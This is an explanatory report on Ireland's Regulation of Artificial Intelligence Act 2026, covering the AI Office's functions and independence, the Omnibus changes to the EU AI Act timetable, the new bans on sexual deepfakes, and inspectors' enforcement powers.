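The Scheme proposed raising money through a levy (Head 111), but the 2026 Act left it out. Section 37 of the Act provides for advances to the AI Office, but no section specifically covers funding for the other authorities' AI work. Those authorities will have to pay for it from their existing budgets or ask the government for more money.

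The plan is for the authorities to share expertise. Section 9 makes the AI Office responsible for helping them get technical, legal and regulatory advice on AI, and Lynch and Davis suggest that this may be meant to satisfy Article 70(3). Sharing is sensible for a body like the Commission for Railway Regulation, which might see one AI case in several years and would have little work for a machine-learning engineer. It is a doubtful substitute for in-house expertise at the WRC or the Data Protection Commission, which cover some of the most common high-risk uses, because an inspector there has to know enough about AI to recognise a suspicious system before there is any reason to call in an expert.

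## What does the AI Office of Ireland do, and how independent is it?

The AI Office of Ireland coordinates the 15 authorities that enforce the EU AI Act, acts as the country's single point of contact, and promotes AI innovation. It has no inspectors and cannot fine companies. It was established on 31 July 2026 under the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Establishment Day) Order 2026* (2026).

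The EU AI Act requires a single point of contact but not a separate office to do the job. Until July, a unit inside the Department did that job on the Minister's behalf. The 2026 Act moved the work to a new body and declared it independent, but also gave the Minister a good deal of influence over the new body's policy, leadership and money.

### What the Office can and cannot do

Section 9 of the 2026 Act gives the Office six functions:

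- coordinating the authorities, so that they apply the EU AI Act consistently
- helping them to cooperate, share information and run joint investigations
- promoting AI innovation and literacy
- making the public more aware of how organisations use AI, and of the rights and duties in the EU AI Act
- helping the authorities to get technical, legal and regulatory expertise
- advising the Minister, when the Minister asks

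If three regulators were looking into the same private hospital, the Office could bring them together, suggest that they send the hospital one set of questions, and find them an engineer who understands the software. It could not send in its own inspector or overrule any of the three. According to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's note to Head 9 of the Scheme, the Office "will not direct enforcement at a sectoral level". Its one formal task in an enforcement case is to assign the adjudicator, who must be the next available person on a numbered list.

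The Office learns a lot about the authorities' work, because they must send it copies of the annual reports they make to the European Commission and tell it when they let a company use a high-risk system before the normal checks are complete. William Fry's *Irish AI Office Loses Market Surveillance Role* (2026) describes the Office's leverage as "coordinative, advisory, and reputational", which seems right. A regulator that ignores the Office breaks no rule, but it may have to explain to 14 other regulators why it interprets the law differently.

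The Scheme would also have had the Office promote the "adoption" of AI. That word is not in the 2026 Act, yet the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment still listed driving adoption among the Office's tasks when it announced the first chief executive. The difference could matter to a school deciding whether to buy AI tutoring software. An office that promotes adoption has a reason not to advise the school to wait, which an office that only promotes AI literacy does not have.

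The Minister can add functions by order under section 10, if they are connected with the existing ones. Either house of the Oireachtas can annul such an order within 21 sitting days.

### The single point of contact

Section 42 makes the Office Ireland's single point of contact and ends the Minister's temporary designation. The section is only two sentences long, and the Scheme describes the work in more detail. According to the notes to Head 32, the Office would represent Ireland at meetings of the European AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act, and would collect and share data on AI incidents and enforcement. Section 44 lets the Office make cooperation agreements with similar bodies abroad. The Scheme would have required it to give a copy of each agreement to the Minister and an Oireachtas committee. The 2026 Act makes giving the Minister a copy optional and no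 longer includes the committee.

Article 70(2) of the EU AI Act requires the single point of contact to be a market surveillance authority. The Scheme would therefore have made the Office one, though with no sector to supervise. The Bill kept only the contact role, so William Fry concluded that Ireland would not comply with the Article unless the Office became a market surveillance authority by some other means.

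The government could fix this without another Act by adding the Office to the designation regulations. It amended those regulations in 2026, but the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's notice of the change refers only to unnamed "further bodies". The practical harm is probably small, since the European Commission and other member states can still contact the Office. But the mistake is odd in a law meant to meet Ireland's EU obligations, particularly since the Scheme had explained how to avoid it.

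### Can the public read the AI register?

Under section 43, the Office must set up an AI register, which Head 37 of the Scheme had proposed as a "National Register". It must contain:

- all instances in Ireland of the practices that Article 5 prohibits
- serious incidents involving high-risk systems, which providers must report under Article 73
- high-risk systems used in critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply and road traffic
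- any other AI incidents or notifications that the EU AI Act requires people to report

The national register includes infrastructure systems because Article 49(5) of the EU AI Act requires each state to register them nationally. Most other high-risk systems listed in Annex III are registered in an EU database, much of which is open to the public.

The first item is hard to apply because section 43 does not specify when the Office enters a case. For the employer in Cork who reads moods from video calls, that could be when an employee complains, when an inspector serves a notice or only when an adjudicator finds an infringement. The Office must correct entries that it learns are wrong, but the section gives the employer no procedure for disputing an entry.

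Section 43 requires the Office to keep the register in a "secure and accessible format" but does not specify who should have access. Sections 38 and 40 require the Office to put its strategy statement and annual report on its website, but section 43 has no equivalent requirement for the register. The most likely reading is that the Office may publish the register but does not have to.

There are good reasons to keep some of it private. A list of the AI systems that help run the electricity grid would help an attacker, and an employer should not be publicly named as a lawbreaker over an unproven complaint. Neither reason applies once an adjudicator has found a breach and a court has confirmed it. The Office could publish the entries for such cases, and yearly totals for the rest, without waiting for the law to change.

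### The cooperation forum

Section 45 requires the Office only to set up a forum where the authorities can cooperate and exchange information. Under Head 34 of the Scheme, the Office would also have chaired the forum and provided its secretariat, each authority would have sent a representative, and the forum would have met at least every three months. The Office can still run the forum this way, but a forum that met once a year would also satisfy the Act.

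The forum's most useful job may be to agree on how to interpret the EU AI Act. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to allow for human oversight, so a nurse using triage software and a recruiter using CV-screening software must be able to overrule the software in much the same way. If the Health Products Regulatory Authority and the Workplace Relations Commission interpret this requirement differently, a hospital that uses both systems will have to follow two standards. The forum can discuss the difference, but it cannot bind a regulator that disagrees or decide which of two regulators takes a case.

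### Can the Minister tell the Office what to do?

Section 9 makes the Office independent in performing its functions, "subject to this Act", but also requires it to have regard to government policy. Under section 11, the Minister can direct the Office in writing to comply with government policies on AI, and the Office must obey.

The Minister cannot give directions about coordinating the authorities, helping them to cooperate or getting them expertise, or about the rules on adjudication and fines in Part 6. Directions can still cover innovation and literacy, public awareness, advice to the Minister and any function that the Minister adds later. The AI register and the regulatory sandbox appear to be open to direction as well, because section 11 exempts only the coordination, cooperation and expertise functions in section 9, and the register and sandbox come from other sections.

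If the government decided that every public hospital should use AI, the Minister could direct the Office to run a training campaign for nurses in support of that policy, but could not direct it to steer the hospitals' regulators towards a lenient reading of the law.

Guidance for the public is harder to classify. If the Office writes a guide for employers on the ban on using AI to read emotions at work, the guide raises public awareness, which is open to direction, but it also encourages consistent enforcement, which is exempt. Section 11 provides no way to separate the two. A direction could not change the ban, which is EU law, but it could affect how strict the guide sounds. This matters because many small firms will read the guide but not the regulation.

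The Minister must lay a copy of each direction before both houses of the Oireachtas, which should make the direction public. But section 11 sets no deadline for this, and it gives neither house the power to annul a direction.

### Who chooses the people in charge?

A seven-member board oversees the Office, and a chief executive runs it. The Scheme would have given the Minister more control over both than the 2026 Act does, as the table shows.

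| | The Scheme | The 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ministerial directions | Any government policy; no exempt functions | Policies on AI only; some functions exempt |
| Appointing the chief executive | The Minister | The board, with the Minister's consent |
| Removing the chief executive | The Minister | The board, after seeking the Minister's views |
| Is the chief executive on the board? | Yes | No, but may attend and speak |
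| Longest total time on the board | 10 years | 8 years |
| Legal cases that the chief executive need not discuss with most Oireachtas committees | Past, present and possible future cases | Present cases only |

The Minister still appoints the board. Normally the Minister can choose only people recommended by the Public Appointments Service, the state's recruitment body, but the Act let the Minister choose the first seven members without it. The Minister could also choose the first chief executive directly. The people who establish how the Office works therefore owe their positions to the Minister, although the stronger rules will apply to their successors. The first board members have terms of at most three or four years, so the normal procedure should take effect by 2029.

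The Minister can remove a board member for misconduct, incapacity, neglect of duty or a serious conflict of interest, or on the much vaguer ground that removal is necessary for the board to do its work effectively. The member must get written reasons and at least 30 working days to respond, and the Minister must consider the board's views. The Minister does not have to inform parliament, but if the board removes the chief executive, its reasons must go before both houses. It would have made more sense to apply that rule to the Minister too, since a politician removing board members is the more obvious threat to the office's independence.

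### Money, staff and openness

The Minister "may advance" money to the Office each year, with the consent of the Minister for Public Expenditure, but the Act sets no minimum. The Office also needs the Minister's approval, and the consent of the Minister for Public Expenditure, to hire staff and set their pay. These arrangements are ordinary for an Irish public body, but they may matter more to the Office's independence than the power of direction. A Minister who dislikes how the Office coordinates the regulators cannot order it to stop, but can refuse its request for more engineers without having to lay that refusal before parliament.

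The Minister is also the notifying authority for seven product laws, and is therefore one of the authorities that the Office coordinates. If the Minister's officials approved assessors too leniently, the Office would have to raise the matter with the Minister, who decides its budget.

The chief executive must answer questions from the Dáil's Public Accounts Committee about spending and efficiency, and from other Oireachtas committees about the Office's general administration. The chief executive may not criticise the merits of government policy before any of these committees, and so could not, for example, tell one that a government plan for AI in schools was a bad idea. The Department's notes trace these provisions to the Gambling Regulation Act 2024, so the restriction is not unusual, but it is more awkward here because the chief executive will probably know more about AI than anyone else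 in the room.

Journalists and researchers will not get much further, because section 139 limits freedom of information requests to records about the general administration of the Office's functions. They could probably get records of its spending on consultants, but probably not the advice it gave the Minister on facial recognition or its correspondence with the Central Bank about credit scoring. Companies need to trust the Office with their trade secrets, but a narrower exemption for commercially sensitive records would have protected those.

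### The critics and the government's answer

The concern about independence that IHREC raised during the committee hearings was partly about the Office. It argued that ministerial and executive control of the Office was inconsistent with the independence the EU AI Act requires of national competent authorities, according to Irish Legal News' *Concerns raised over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI law*.

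The Bill changed the legal basis of IHREC's argument. The EU requirement covers market surveillance authorities and notifying authorities, and the Office now appears to be neither, so the government could answer that the requirement does not apply to the Office. But then Ireland's single point of contact lacks the status required by Article 70(2). If the government fixes this by designating the Office, IHREC's argument applies again, and the Minister's remaining powers would have to meet the EU standard.

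According to the summary in VideoParlament's *Paul Murphy*, the People Before Profit TD told the Dáil that putting the Office under the enterprise department ranked the growth of industry above public safety, and that this priority had shaped the Office's remit as well as its location. The Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence had wanted the Office outside any government department. The committee got part of what it asked for, since the Office is a separate legal body that can sue and own property. But the Scheme keeps the Office "under the aegis" of the Department, which means that the Department is responsible for it within government.

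The government says the Office is both independent and accountable. Burke called it a "strong, independent institution", as quoted by Lynch and Davis, and the Oireachtas' *Explanatory Memorandum* to the Bill uses similar words. In the Scheme's notes, the government defended the power of direction as a balance between the Office's independence and the need for consistent government policy, and pointed out that the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission has worked under a similar power since 2014. In the same notes, it defended ministerial appointment of the chief executive as "democratic oversight", but it later gave up that power for every chief executive after the first.

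This is a fair answer for the promotional functions, because elected politicians should decide whether the State spends money on AI training. Independence matters more when the Office helps regulators to interpret the law, and the Act protects it from directions in that work. Murphy's objection is harder to answer, because an office that gets its budget from the ministry for business and has to promote innovation may favour industry even if nobody tells it to. The damage would be limited, because the Office cannot drop a case against a company or reduce a fine.

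### The first months

The first chief executive is Paul Byrne, previously executive director of education, innovation and artificial intelligence at the Medical Council, which regulates doctors. He had also worked for the utilities regulator and the regulator of health and social care professionals, and he sits on a World Health Organization expert group on regulating AI in health. His career has been in regulation, not the technology industry, which is some reassurance on Murphy's point.

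The board followed on 5 August, in the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board* (2026). The chair is Mary Doyle, a former deputy secretary general in the civil service. The other members are:

- Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin who studies companies and the regulation of technology
- Michelle Kearney, an official in the Department who led the work of setting up the Office
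- Siobhan Noble, chief data and AI officer at the financial services company Carne
- Donal Rooney, an accountant and former finance director
- Alessandra Sala, senior director of AI and data science at the image library Shutterstock
- Alan Smeaton, emeritus professor of computing at Dublin City University

Irish Legal News' *Mary Doyle takes the helm at AI Office of Ireland* names the two companies; the official announcement does not. Both companies could have an interest in how Ireland applies the EU AI Act. Under section 23, a board member with a material interest in a matter must disclose it and leave the meeting while the others discuss it. This rule should be enough for a board that never handles cases against companies.

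Kearney's appointment is more questionable. She knows the Office better than anyone and will be useful to a new board, but she works for the department the Office is supposed to be independent of. The Act bars sitting politicians and the Office's own staff from the board, but not the department's officials.

The board has much of the expertise that Rose Conway-Walsh asked for in the Dáil. Computer science is well covered. Doyle has experience of civil society as a board member of The Wheel, an association of charities, and Rooney as a board member of Oxfam Ireland. The Department says the board also has expertise in consumer protection. But none of the seven official biographies mentions work on employment rights or equality law, although the ban on using AI to read emotions at work is one of the first rules that the authorities can enforce.

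The announcements of Byrne's and the board's appointments give no staff or budget figures. The Office must produce a three-year strategy "as soon as practicable", which should show how it plans to use its resources. Because the Office existed for only five months of 2026, section 40 requires its first annual report to cover that period and all of 2027, so the report is not due until the end of June 2028.

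## Which duties can be enforced now, and which come later?

Most of the EU AI Act now applies, but its most demanding duties, those for high-risk AI systems, do not start until December 2027. Until then, Irish regulators can act mainly against prohibited practices and breaches of the transparency rules. Two of the 13 market surveillance authorities started without the power to seek fines, and those two are responsible for much of the law that already applies.

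The table shows the position in December 2026. Most of its dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is the final text of the Omnibus. The rest come from *Article 113*, an online copy of the EU AI Act's amended timetable. The digest by Lynch and Davis predates the final text, and its own table and footnotes give conflicting dates. "Stand-alone" systems are those in the eight fields of Annex III, such as recruitment software.

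| Duty | Applies from | Later dates and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025 | Weaker since 27 July 2026 |
| The eight original bans (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 | None |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 for models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| National rules on penalties (Article 99) | 2 August 2025 | Ireland had none until 31 July 2026 |
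| European Commission fines for general-purpose models (Article 101) | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Transparency (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for marking the output of systems already on the market |
| Two new bans on sexual material (Article 5) | 2 December 2026 | None |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Older systems mostly exempt; 2 August 2030 for those meant for public authorities |
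| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | The same |

*Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* lists a later compliance date for older general-purpose models, which the European AI Office supervises. For example, a company that released a model in spring 2025 has until August 2027 to comply.

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 took effect at the same time as the bans but is much weaker. Companies originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they have to take measures to help staff learn, but don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Irish regulators have little means of enforcing even this, because the 2026 Act provides neither a contravention notice nor an administrative fine for a breach.

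### How the Omnibus moved the dates

The Omnibus postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The European Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The European Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026 (Fazlioglu, *Rewriting the rules of AI*, 2026). The Parliament voted for the text on 16 June and the Council approved it on 29 June. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. An EU regulation normally enters into force 20 days after publication, which would have been 13 August. The high-risk duties would then have begun to apply on 2 August and stopped applying 11 days later.

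The European Union says in the preamble that the delay was mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were late. Standards matter because the EU AI Act's requirements are broad. For example, a provider of CV-screening software must make it accurate, and a standard would specify how to measure accuracy and document the result. Without one, each company has to guess what a regulator will accept.

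The other reason for the delay is that the authorities weren't ready, which reflects poorly on the governments that approved it, because setting them up was their job. Ireland named its first authorities on time but gave them powers under the EU AI Act only in July 2026. Companies should not suffer for this, but neither should the job applicants and patients whom the rules protect, who must now wait longer for that protection.

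The new dates do not depend on the standards being ready. The preamble only directs the Commission to have standards and guidance in place in good time, so companies could again face a deadline without finished standards in late 2027.

The delay also postpones the test for what counts as high-risk, so strictly speaking no system has that status yet. This appears to hold back other rules that depend on the status, such as the duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk medical software.

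### Systems already on the market

Many high-risk systems will be exempt from the duties even after the new dates. Under Article 111(2), a system already on the market when the duties start is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. According to the Omnibus preamble, this exemption covers all copies of the same type and model, including those sold later. If a company lawfully sells one copy of its CV-screening software in November 2027, it can keep selling it in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design has not changed.

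The exemption gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and to avoid major redesigns afterwards. Its effect will depend on what regulators treat as a significant change. Most software changes often, and a strict regulator might decide that retraining a system on new data is enough to end the exemption.

Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Triage software that a public hospital bought in 2026 could therefore run for almost four years before the requirements apply to it. The exemption does not cover prohibited practices, however old the system is.

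### The new bans on sexual material

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has contained two more bans. One covers AI that generates or alters realistic nude or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. EU lawmakers were responding partly to "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The other covers AI that generates or alters child sexual abuse material, except where national law provides a defence, such as for police work or for testing whether a system's safeguards work.

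A provider breaks the rules if it offers a system intended for making such material. The provider of a general image generator also breaks them if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and correct misuse. Safeguards could include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse.

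An inspector would therefore have to judge whether a company's filters were good enough by current technical standards. A single shocking image would not prove them inadequate, because the user might have worked hard to get around the safeguards. The test is sensible, but a small regulator would probably need outside engineers to apply it.

A deployer breaches the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. An advertising agency that makes ordinary adverts with a badly protected image generator does not breach it, even if the generator's provider does. The ban does not cover people who use an app privately, because the EU AI Act does not treat personal, non-professional users as deployers, but criminal law may still apply to them. Where criminal law also applies to a company, the authorities must respect the rule against punishing the same conduct twice.

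The ban on non-consensual images leaves out cartoons and changes that do not make an existing image more explicit, such as a new background.

### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The Omnibus gave providers four more months, until 2 December 2026, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026. Providers of systems launched from 2 August onwards had to comply from launch. The extension has ended, so the duty now applies to both groups.

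The other transparency duties were not delayed. Since 2 August, the provider of a shop's chatbot has had to design it so that customers learn they are dealing with a machine, and a company that publishes a deepfake has had to disclose that the content is artificial. The European Commission has published guidelines on these duties, and there is a voluntary code of practice on marking, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026). If the Commission finds the code inadequate, it can adopt common rules instead.

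### The two regulators left out of the fining system

Two paragraphs of a definition in section 78 did not come into operation on 31 July. One contains only the name of Coimisiún na Meán, and the other only the name of the Data Protection Commission.

The definition lists the 11 "applicable" market surveillance authorities that can use the Part 6 procedure for fines. An applicable authority must consent before a case goes to an adjudicator, so other authorities cannot send one there. The Central Bank and the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission are not on the list because they have their own procedures. On 31 July, therefore, only 11 of the 13 market surveillance authorities could seek fines under the EU AI Act.

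The two regulators can still inspect and serve notices, because those powers belong to every "relevant" market surveillance authority, a wider term in section 2 that covers all the designated ones. If a radio station broadcast an AI-generated interview with a politician without disclosing that it was fake, Coimisiún na Meán could serve a contravention notice. Ignoring the notice without a reasonable excuse would be a criminal offence, but the regulator could not seek an administrative fine for the original breach.

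If the final allocation is similar to the Scheme's, the two missing regulators are responsible for many of the duties that apply today. The Scheme listed Article 50 only under Coimisiún na Meán and gave both regulators parts of Article 5. By contrast, the Commission for Railway Regulation can already use the fining procedure, although the high-risk duties for the cableways it regulates do not start until August 2028.

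The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment gave no reason for the exception in its notice of the commencement order. One possible explanation is that Coimisiún na Meán and the Data Protection Commission already have procedures for fines under other laws, and the Department wants to decide how the new one should fit with them. This is a guess, and it does not explain why the Oireachtas named them in section 78. Late designation is a less likely explanation. Coimisiún na Meán joined the list of authorities only after the Act came into operation, but the Workplace Relations Commission joined at the same time and was not left out, and the Data Protection Commission had been on the list since 2025.

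The Minister can end the exception at any time with another order under section 1, without a new Act. Readers can check whether the two regulators can seek fines by looking for a second commencement order in the Irish Statute Book.

The Data Protection Commission also has powers under data protection law, which do not depend on the 2026 Act. A company that trained a system on personal data without a legal basis could still face a fine under those powers. The Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews five years of its AI supervision, on subjects including children's data and automated decisions.

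### The legislation promised for autumn

When the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment announced the AI Office's first chief executive, it also promised further legislation "in the Autumn". It said the EU AI Act was complex and some requirements, including the Omnibus amendments, still had to be given effect in Irish law. The Department did not name a Bill or mention the two regulators. Readers can check the legislation's progress on the Oireachtas website, which lists every published Bill and its stage.

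The 2026 Act may not clearly cover the new bans. President Connolly signed it on 21 July, six days before the Omnibus took effect, and Section 2 defines the EU AI Act by its 2024 number and date, without the words "as amended". A company accused of selling a nudification app could argue that the Irish powers extend only to the eight original bans. That argument would probably fail, because Ireland must enforce Article 5 as it now stands, but a short amendment would remove the doubt.

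The Omnibus also changed how the nine fundamental rights bodies get information. Under the 2024 text, the Ombudsman for Children, for example, could demand documents about a high-risk system directly from the company. Under the new Article 77, the Ombudsman asks the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the company if necessary. The Ombudsman can still ask the company directly where other laws allow it. The change spares companies duplicate requests, but it makes the rights bodies depend on how quickly the authority acts.

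The autumn legislation may also be what the Workplace Relations Commission (WRC) was waiting for when it told the public to expect further powers.

### What could a regulator act on today?

The ban already applies to the employer in Cork who reads moods from video calls, and the WRC is among the authorities whose role in the fining system began on 31 July. Its inspectors could serve a prohibition notice and start the procedure that leads to an adjudicator. They would be wise to collect evidence that the employer used the software after 31 July 2026, since a fine for earlier use would be open to challenge on the ground that Ireland had no penalty at the time. The employer's best defence would be the ban's exception for medical or safety uses, but that exception does not cover checking whether staff look enthusiastic in meetings.

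The high-risk duties do not yet cover the CV-screening software that ranks applicants for a warehouse job. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment among the fields whose rules the Omnibus postponed. If the provider has never tested the software for bias and has no technical documentation, the WRC cannot seek a fine for either failure before December 2027. It cannot serve a contravention notice either, because section 71 allows these notices only for breaches of Article 50 and of five high-risk duties that have not started.

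The WRC may still be able to stop the software if it does serious harm. Section 72 allows a prohibition notice against an AI product that presents a risk to fundamental rights, even if the product is not high-risk. If the software consistently ranked women below equally qualified men, an inspector could rely on that power now.

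## What can inspectors demand, order and seize?

Inspectors can enter business premises without a warrant, demand records and passwords, and buy AI products under a cover identity. They can order a company to fix a system, take it off the market or destroy it. The 2026 Act calls inspectors "authorised officers". Each market surveillance authority appoints its own, except the Central Bank, which uses its existing powers under financial law.

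The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment modelled the inspectors' powers and the two main notices on Ireland's product-safety regulations of 2024. Several regulators already use similar powers, but some of these powers suit physical products better than software.

### How a problem reaches a regulator

Section 61 lets people complain about an AI system even if it has not harmed them. Authorities must take complaints into account in their market surveillance, so several weak complaints about one product could still point to a pattern. Section 62 applies Ireland's whistleblower law, the Protected Disclosures Act 2014, so an employer may not, for example, punish an engineer for reporting that its image generator lacks safeguards.

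Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents themselves. These include deaths, serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did. According to the Department's note to Head 42 of the Scheme, the final deadlines are two days for disrupted infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for most other cases, counted from when the provider or deployer learns of the incident.

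If software controlling traffic lights caused a fatal crash, its provider would have at most ten days to report it. The provider would also have to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective measures. Under the EU AI Act, providers whose systems already come under equivalent EU reporting rules need to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Like the other duties for high-risk systems, the duty to report appears not to apply yet.

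A fundamental rights body's request for testing can also start a case. Head 44 would have required the authority to take "all necessary steps" to assess the system, or to explain why it thought no action was needed, which is more than section 59 requires.

Authorities can also investigate without a complaint or report, for example to check whether a provider has wrongly classified its own system. The EU AI Act lets providers decide that their systems in the Annex III fields are not high-risk if the systems meet certain criteria, and providers have an incentive to do so because high-risk systems face stricter rules. Heads 53 and 54 of the General Scheme described how an authority would evaluate risky or misclassified systems. The 2026 Act has no equivalent sections, probably because Articles 79 and 80 of the EU AI Act already set out both procedures.

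### Entry, records and passwords

Under section 70 of the Act, published by the Houses of the Oireachtas, inspectors may enter any place where they reasonably suspect that someone makes, sells, uses or keeps an AI product, or keeps records about one. This includes vehicles, ships and aircraft. Once inside, they can:

- search the premises and inspect products and records
- copy records, take photographs and make recordings
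- secure a room or a computer for later inspection
- operate computers and require people to give them passwords
- require free samples for testing
- take products and records away, if they reasonably suspect a breach

A "record" can be an algorithm, a data set or computer code, even if the company claims it is confidential. At the employer in Cork, inspectors could copy the mood-reading software's logs to see whose moods it assessed and when. They could also require the manager who bought the software to explain what it was for.

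Inspectors can do much of this work without a visit. They can send anyone a notice demanding information, including records that the person does not hold but has the power to obtain. A Dublin company could not refuse to hand over its test results simply because they were on a server in Frankfurt.

Inspectors can also buy or otherwise acquire products under a cover identity, in person or remotely. This is especially useful for online services, because a company that recognised a regulator's account could switch on stronger safeguards for that account alone. An inspector could subscribe to a nudification app as an ordinary customer and see what it allows. Head 52 expressly allowed inspectors to reverse-engineer samples (take them apart to learn how they work). Section 70 refers instead to "testing and technical analysis", which probably includes reverse-engineering.

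### When do inspectors need a warrant?

Inspectors need a warrant to enter a home unless the occupier consents, which will matter for start-ups run from home. A District Court judge can issue the warrant if an inspector shows, on oath or affirmation, reasonable grounds for suspecting that the home contains a product, information or evidence that the inspector needs. The warrant lasts up to a month and permits reasonable force. Inspectors also need a warrant to enter any premises for a joint inspection with the European Commission under section 76.

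Inspectors need no warrant for other business premises, and section 70 lets them use reasonable force there too. This goes further than the Scheme, which allowed entry without a warrant only "at all reasonable times" and mentioned force only for entry with a warrant. Under the Act, an inspector who cannot get in can still apply for a warrant. A careful inspector will probably do so before forcing entry, since a judge's approval makes the search harder to challenge.

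The Act also protects people under investigation. If an inspector requires someone to make a statement, prosecutors generally cannot use it against that person in a criminal trial, except for offences such as obstructing an inspector. Companies do not have to show inspectors confidential legal advice. If a company and an inspector disagree about whether a document is legal advice, the inspector may take it only if its contents are kept secret, such as in a sealed envelope, until the High Court decides.

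### Training data and source code

Section 58 gives authorities access to the documentation of high-risk systems and to the data providers used to train, validate and test them. For example, the Workplace Relations Commission could check whether CV-screening software was trained mostly on data about men's careers.

Source code, the instructions that programmers write, has stronger protection because it can be one of a company's most valuable secrets. Under Article 74(13) of the EU AI Act, an authority must give reasons for requesting it. The authority must need the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and it must already have tried tests and audits based on the data and documentation, or found them insufficient. The Department's note to Head 38 calls this a "last-resort investigative tool".

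For many AI systems, inspectors may learn less from the code than from the data, because a system's behaviour depends largely on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Neither section 58 nor Article 74(13) mentions weights, so a provider could dispute whether "source code" includes them.

Section 70 makes the position less clear, because it defines records to include code and has no last-resort condition. Read literally, it would let an inspector demand a high-risk system's source code on the first day of an investigation. The provider could object that Article 74(13) takes priority as EU law, and would probably be right. Section 58 covers only high-risk systems, so inspectors would have to rely on section 70 to obtain the code of other systems.

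### The notices and orders

The table shows the five main measures. Inspectors can take four of them on their own authority, but only a court can make a forfeiture order.

| Measure | Trigger | Effect | Appeal | Position during an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contravention notice (section 71) | Suspected breach of Article 16, 23, 24, 26, 27(3) or 50 | The company must correct the breach, or stop selling, recall or destroy the product | District Court, 14 working days | Not in force until the court confirms it |
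| Prohibition notice (section 72) | Suspected breach of Article 5, or a product that presents a risk | The company must keep the product off the market, recall it or destroy it | District Court, 7 working days | Can be in force unless the court suspends it |
| Seizure and disposal (section 73) | A product that appears to present a risk | The inspector takes the product and may destroy it | District, Circuit or High Court, depending on the product's value; 14 working days | Seizure stands unless the court suspends it; destruction normally waits |
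| Forfeiture order (section 74) | A product that endangers health and safety even when people store and use it properly | The authority takes ownership; the court decides what happens to the product | Circuit Court; section 74 sets no time limit | The District Court can delay the order |
| Notice to remove online content (section 75) | A serious risk that nothing else can effectively remove | The company must remove content about the product or display a warning | High Court, 14 working days | In force unless the court suspends it |

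The Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) gives the time limit for appealing a contravention notice as 14 days, but the Act allows 14 working days, or almost three weeks.

A risk to fundamental rights is enough for a prohibition notice or a seizure but not for forfeiture. An inspector could therefore seize CV-screening software that discriminates against women but could not obtain a forfeiture order, because the software does not endanger anyone's health or safety.

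Section 75 covers content that refers to a dangerous product, such as a download page or an advertisement. It does not provide for removing a deepfake made with the product. If the company does not comply, the inspector can seek to have internet companies restrict access to the site.

The Scheme would have allowed inspectors to issue a contravention notice for any breach of the EU AI Act. Section 71 limits these notices to breaches of listed provisions. The list still covers most of a provider's main duties because it includes Article 16, which brings many of them together. But it omits Article 73, so an inspector cannot issue a contravention notice solely because a provider failed to report a serious incident.

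An Irish case can also affect sales elsewhere in the EU. If the problem extends beyond Ireland, the authority must inform the European Commission and the other member states, and the company must correct it throughout the EU. If the company fails to act, the authority must itself restrict or withdraw the product and notify the Commission and the other member states. They then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. If none of them objects, the Irish measure counts as justified.

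### Why can a prohibition notice bind during an appeal?

If an appeal automatically suspended a prohibition notice, a company could keep selling a dangerous system until the case ended. Contravention notices can wait until an appeal is decided because they usually deal with less urgent problems, such as a shop's chatbot not telling customers it is a machine.

An inspector can make a prohibition notice take effect as soon as the company receives it. Otherwise, the notice takes effect on a date the inspector chooses or when the seven working days for an appeal have passed, whichever is later, even if an appeal is still under way. Under Head 56 of the General Scheme, a notice without immediate effect would not have taken effect until any appeal was decided.

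This rule makes sense for a nudification app but could be hard on a small firm with a single product. The inspector needs only a reasonable suspicion, and the risk need not be "serious", the word used in Head 56. Section 72 provides no compensation if a judge later cancels the notice. The firm can ask the District Court to suspend the notice during the appeal. That request may matter more than the appeal, because a firm with no sales may not survive until the judgment.

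Section 72 mainly covers the supply of products, so it is awkward to use against an organisation that uses a product but doesn't supply it. The employer in Cork has nothing to take off the market. An inspector would probably have to use the power to add directions for remedying a breach, and direct the employer to turn off the mood-reading software.

### What if a company ignores a notice?

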